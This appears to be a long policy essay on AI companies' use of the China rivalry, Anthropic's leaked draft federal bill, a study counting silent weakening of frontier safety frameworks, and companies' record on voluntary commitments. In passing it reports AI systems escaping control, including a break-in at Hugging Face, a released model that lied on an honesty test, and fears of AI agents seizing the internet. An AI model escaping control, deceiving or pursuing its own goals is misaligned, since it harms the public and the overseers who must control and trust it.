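### Restraint that takes the rivalry seriously

Some people who want AI development to slow down accept that the rivalry is a real obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *The Closing Window*, written for the institute, Barnett (2026) agrees that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification.

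Under the plan Barnett analyses, states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rivals check that they had done so. He considers this feasible for now because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips sit in relatively few large data centres. It gets harder as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. He estimates from existing research that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

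Barnett reverses the usual argument from rivalry. If rivalry makes it dangerous to slow down alone, a government that takes it seriously has a reason to negotiate soon. The main objection is political, because rival states would have to admit inspectors to sites that may include military ones. Barnett lists refusing inspectors among the ways governments could lose the option of restraint, though he considers such a refusal reversible.

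### When rivalry makes a policy stricter

Anthropic cited rivalry mainly to ask for more government involvement. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious purpose was clear, so it argued that the government should be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. When the White House published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it but called for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

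Abiri blurs this difference. He cites Anthropic among the companies seeking regulatory relief, quoting its request to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". But the sentence continues "at the federal agencies", so Anthropic was asking the government to adopt AI faster in its own offices, not to loosen the rules on developers.

In September 2025 Anthropic also tightened its own terms. It already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could reach its models through subsidiaries abroad. The new terms barred any company more than half owned by firms based in China or another country Anthropic does not serve, wherever the company operates. Anthropic argued that China can compel such firms to share data and help its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help train competing models.

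Anthropic's ban is better evidence of sincere concern than a request for lighter rules, because the company gave up paying customers. But the ban also made it harder for Chinese developers to learn from Claude's answers, so Anthropic benefited commercially too. Rivalry can lead companies to tighten or loosen their rules. Ten months before the ban, Meta had cited competition with China when it opened its models to the American military.

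### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Its main terms, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, were these:

- Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to independent evaluators. They could pay the evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the result.
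- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could do so.
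- The law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill did more to protect the company from the government than to protect the public from AI. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that states would lose the power to halt a dangerous model, while the federal government would have to meet "an absurdly high bar" to use its own power to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that without government licences, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He still called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced that summer.

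The threshold for a suspension is high. Business Today notes that none of the 2026 incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would therefore probably not have justified a suspension, unless officials could persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent. The draft does require developers to report such escapes.

Industry objected from the opposite side. Constantin reports that Sacks, who had left the White House by then, warned that the bill could cover too much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

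Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended Anthropic's draft bill while promising to revise it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his replies. Cimino said the risk threshold came from California law and probably needed another look. He also said that courts should apply a meaningful standard, because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, and that Anthropic would make clearer that states keep an important role.

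None of these replies mentions China. Anthropic's recent history better explains its caution. The Pentagon had excluded it as a supply-chain risk, and in June Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that a company might reasonably want weaker emergency powers if it did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic may also have a commercial motive, since a suspension reduces revenue no matter who orders it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

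### Telling a constraint from a convenient reason

A company constrained by rivalry with China should take it into account even when doing so hurts its other interests, while a company that only uses rivalry as a convenient reason will cite it for things it already wanted and drop it when its interests change. A single statement rarely shows which is true, but comparing statements over time can help.

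Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that in 2025 both OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before the Chinese company became well known. DeepSeek's success cannot have caused those requests, but it gave the companies a better argument and may have made the requests seem more urgent.

OpenAI's view of state laws changed while the rivalry continued. Chris Lehane signed the 2025 submission, which presented relief from state laws as a way to deny China an advantage. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the first pause in training, he promised that OpenAI would support such laws until Congress acted. The company now had an interest in rules that would also bind its competitors, though Lehane may simply have come to think the danger was greater. Either way, competition with China had not been a decisive objection to state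 laws.

Anthropic's position on state laws has been more consistent than its critics suggest, but its own interests have also influenced it. When it backed SB 53 in 2025, it said it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Its draft bill four months later would have overridden some state rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued that the draft didn't meet Anthropic's own standard because it was weaker than the company's June proposals. Anthropic still held the same principle, but it had become readier to say that a federal law was strong enough to override state rules.

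Dario Amodei's statements are the hardest to interpret. In July 2023 he told senators that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". CNA reports that in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down because he feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months. Chinese developers had become stronger competitors by then, so rivalry alone would have given him more reason to oppose a slowdown. He could have sincerely changed his position after deciding that losing control of AI was the greater danger. But Anthropic was now one of the leading developers, and an industry-wide slowdown could help it stay there.

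A company's request would be more convincing if granting it would make the company lose its lead. For example, the leading American developer could ask Washington to negotiate limits that China could verify, and accept inspection of its own data centres first.

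## How often policies change, and in which direction

The cases so far came to light because someone spotted a deletion, leaked a contract or filed a lawsuit. They can show how a cause works but not how often developers loosen their policies, because a watchdog has more reason to publicise a dropped promise than a strengthened one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu counted all the changes in twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

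### How to count a change

By July 2026, five of the twelve developers with a safety framework had published only one numbered or dated version. The other seven had made 19 revisions in total, eight of them by Anthropic. Zhu traced twelve of the 19. Anthropic had published five of the seven untraced revisions with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

The procedure for each revision had five steps:

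1. List every commitment in the older version, meaning any statement of what the developer will, intends to or may do. A plain description of practice, such as "we test our models", counts as a firm commitment.
2. Find each commitment's counterpart in the newer version, and list any new commitments.
3. Decide whether the difference is material. It is if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone does not count.
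4. Label each material change as strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated (to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations) or added. A change that goes both ways counts as weakened.
5. Read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and ask whether someone who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

If the answer to the last question is yes, the change is announced. If the account mentions the kind of commitment that changed but not how, the change is partially announced. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". If the account does not mention the change even in general terms, the change is silent.

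The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader of the account would miss, and it has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share left unannounced is 57 percent if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 24 percent if they count as announced (the lenient rate).

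OpenAI announced the clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release, but not a footnote saying that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High danger threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures. Human readers had noticed this without a coding scheme. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete.

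### Which way the commitments moved

The older versions contained about 540 commitments. Developers materially changed 306 of them, and 230 of those changes (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Nine of the twelve revisions loosened more commitments than they strengthened.

Developers weakened 75 percent of the existing commitments they changed, if mixed changes count as weakened, and 70 percent without the mixed cases. The 75 percent also leaves out 173 new commitments, which matters more. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the weakened share would be 48 percent of all material changes. That figure probably understates the weakening, because some additions say only that a company "may" do something, and a new duty to publish a report does not replace a lost duty to stop.

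The count also weights every commitment equally. In 2026 Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its rule for models that cross its high-risk threshold, and said so in its changelog. That is one change among 81, and most of the others were additions, so Meta's revision looks like one of the less severe. Counting can also make a revision look worse than readers found it. OpenAI loosened 30 of the 32 old commitments it changed in April 2025, yet said the update brought "stronger requirements". A critic who called the new text "totally inadequate" still judged it "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it finally dealt with the risk from misaligned models inside the company.

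### What the developers' accounts leave out

xAI made four of the twelve revisions and published no account of any of them. In the other eight, 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent) were silent by the strict count and 118 (30 percent) by the lenient one. These rates depend partly on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu grouped the changes by document section, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

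Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict count, did not mention 58 of the 86 changes. One of the omitted changes ended a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

On the strict count, developers were silent about 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the changes were independent, and it runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient count, the figures are 33 and 30 percent. Developers were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to say which way the commitment had moved. For example, Google DeepMind used to define one of its thresholds as AI progress accelerating substantially,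 such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In 2025 it removed the number and the dates, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is that the people writing changelogs may record only the changes they intended, but this would not make weakenings less visible than strengthenings. The second is that organisations may advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. The evidence fits the second explanation better, but it does not show an intention to hide anything, since the people writing changelogs may just be proud of the new measures.

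Zhu proposes legally requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. The justification that California requires and the changelog that the EU code requires can both describe changes only by theme. A redline is more complete. For example, when Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose left two unclear or unmentioned.

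### Testing the causes against the counts

The revisions differ enough to test some of the proposed causes. The table leaves out two xAI revisions that together changed only five old commitments.

| New version | Developer | Old commitments changed | Of which loosened | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic (RSP 2.0) | 57 | 47 (82%) | 22 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 |
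| August 2025 | xAI | 27 | 17 (63%) | 7 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 (74%) | 8 |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic (RSP 3.0) | 60 | 56 (93%) | 26 |
| April 2026 | Meta | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 |
| June 2026 | xAI | 34 | 24 (71%) | 10 |
| July 2026 | Naver | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 |

Policies began to loosen before the change of administration. RSP 2.0, which Anthropic published three weeks before Donald Trump won the election, loosened 82 percent of the old commitments it changed. Together, the eleven later revisions loosened 73 percent of the old commitments they changed. RSP 2.0 also weakened the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up sixteen months later. In 2023, the company had committed to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. In 2024,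 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and kept a pause only for narrower cases. Anthropic did not mention this change in its account of the revision.

Naver's figures are also evidence against American politics being the main cause. Naver is South Korean and has much less to fear from the US government than OpenAI or Anthropic does, yet its share is close to the average. The comparison is rough because only a summary of its 2024 framework is public in English.

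Competition is a plausible explanation for the two most one-sided revisions, since OpenAI and Anthropic both cited rivals' behaviour as a reason for flexibility. It explains the differences between revisions less well. Google DeepMind's figure for loosening fell from 74 percent in September 2025 to 38 percent seven months later, though nobody has suggested that its rivals became less of a threat in between. The company may have already loosened what it most wanted to by then.

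Law had mixed effects. Revisions that developers completed before SB 53 took effect loosened 78 percent of the old commitments they changed, and later revisions loosened 72 percent, a small difference. Legal requirements appear to have weakened at least one promise. Microsoft had voluntarily promised reviews every six months, but said it changed the interval "to align with regulatory obligations", and the EU code calls for an assessment every twelve months.

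Twelve revisions are too few to isolate a cause, and only one of them came before the change of administration. If the president made no difference, that revision would have a one-in-twelve chance of having the highest share, so even that result would be weak evidence. It actually ranked below OpenAI's revision and RSP 3.0. The 306 changes add little information beyond the twelve revisions, because the 60 changes to old commitments in RSP 3.0 came from one decision by one company.

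The revisions also cover long periods. OpenAI's revision covers December 2023 to April 2025, and in that time the United States changed presidents, DeepSeek's success unsettled the industry, and OpenAI released many models and learned from them. Any of these could explain the 30 loosened commitments.

### How reliable the coding is

No human coded the texts independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed about a third of its 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Further Claude runs repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed. This process cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, mostly by moving changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, and the share of weakenings from 77 to 75 percent.

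Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 changes. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two models scored 0.92 against Zhu on the direction of change, but about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. The gap between 70 and 52 percent depends on that distinction, so it is much less certain than the finding that most changes weakened policies.

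Anthropic makes the models that did the coding, and its framework was one of the texts they coded. If the models favoured the company, the bias cannot have been large, because the two Anthropic revisions that were traced rank second and third for loosening.

### What human readers found

Human scorers reached similar conclusions about two of the same revisions. Stelling and colleagues compared the versions that xAI and Google DeepMind published during their study. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. It also replaced firm wording with "may", so a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".

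Google DeepMind made more changes. It had promised that its safety cases "will be updated", but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed its release decisions to take into account the risk that competitors already create. Each change lowered the company's score on at least one criterion. Stelling and colleagues warn that when a company gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed its policy because it learned something or because it was backing away from its commitments. They cite RSP 3.0 as a weakening that Anthropic did explain.

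Their work supports Zhu's less than it first appears to, because Zhu used several of their examples to set the coding rules. They also looked mainly for weakenings, while Zhu found that xAI had strengthened ten commitments in the same revision.

A panel of reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index considered only the most important promise, to pause near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this commitment, which it called "moving the goalposts", though Meta's revision looks mild in Zhu's count.

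The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed Anthropic had deleted its White House pledges, keeps a log called the AI Policy Watchtower. It records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, so it can contain changes that a comparison of numbered versions would miss. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework this way, so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. The log provides examples of changes but not a rate, because it does not measure how much text stayed the same.

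### Whether companies kept their promises

All these counts measure changes in policy text rather than conduct. The fullest study of conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the promises companies made to Joe Biden's White House in 2023 and 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

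The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

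A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish any. Security is especially hard to score because describing a defence in detail can help an attacker. Other scores are too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no such products. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

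The study has no scores from before 2023, so it cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. The study also ends three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot test whether companies became less careful after the officials who had collected the promises left.

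Companies were slower to keep a later pledge. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten had not publicly met every part of the promise by then. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, by which time 20 had signed the pledge.

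Publishing a framework does not mean following it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three disputed releases from the Watchtower log:

- xAI set a limit in August 2025. It would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to coding models.
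- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. Critics said that its framework then required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods.
- Google updated its Deep Think system the same month, and the system's score on a reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that it had run additional ones.

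Zhu records that in June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general promise to judge whether risks are acceptable. The company had already departed from the limit ten months earlier.

Gallagher concludes that companies break safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The three cases fit that conclusion, but a log of violations leaves out promises that companies kept to their own disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it decided to apply its strictest security to Astra in August 2026. Nobody has counted both the broken promises and the ones kept despite a disadvantage.

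A fairer measure would follow the same behaviour over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly tests which of more than 400 social issues OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss. The system detected policy changes that the companies had not announced. This method works for refusals because anyone can question a chatbot, but it cannot show whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised in its framework.
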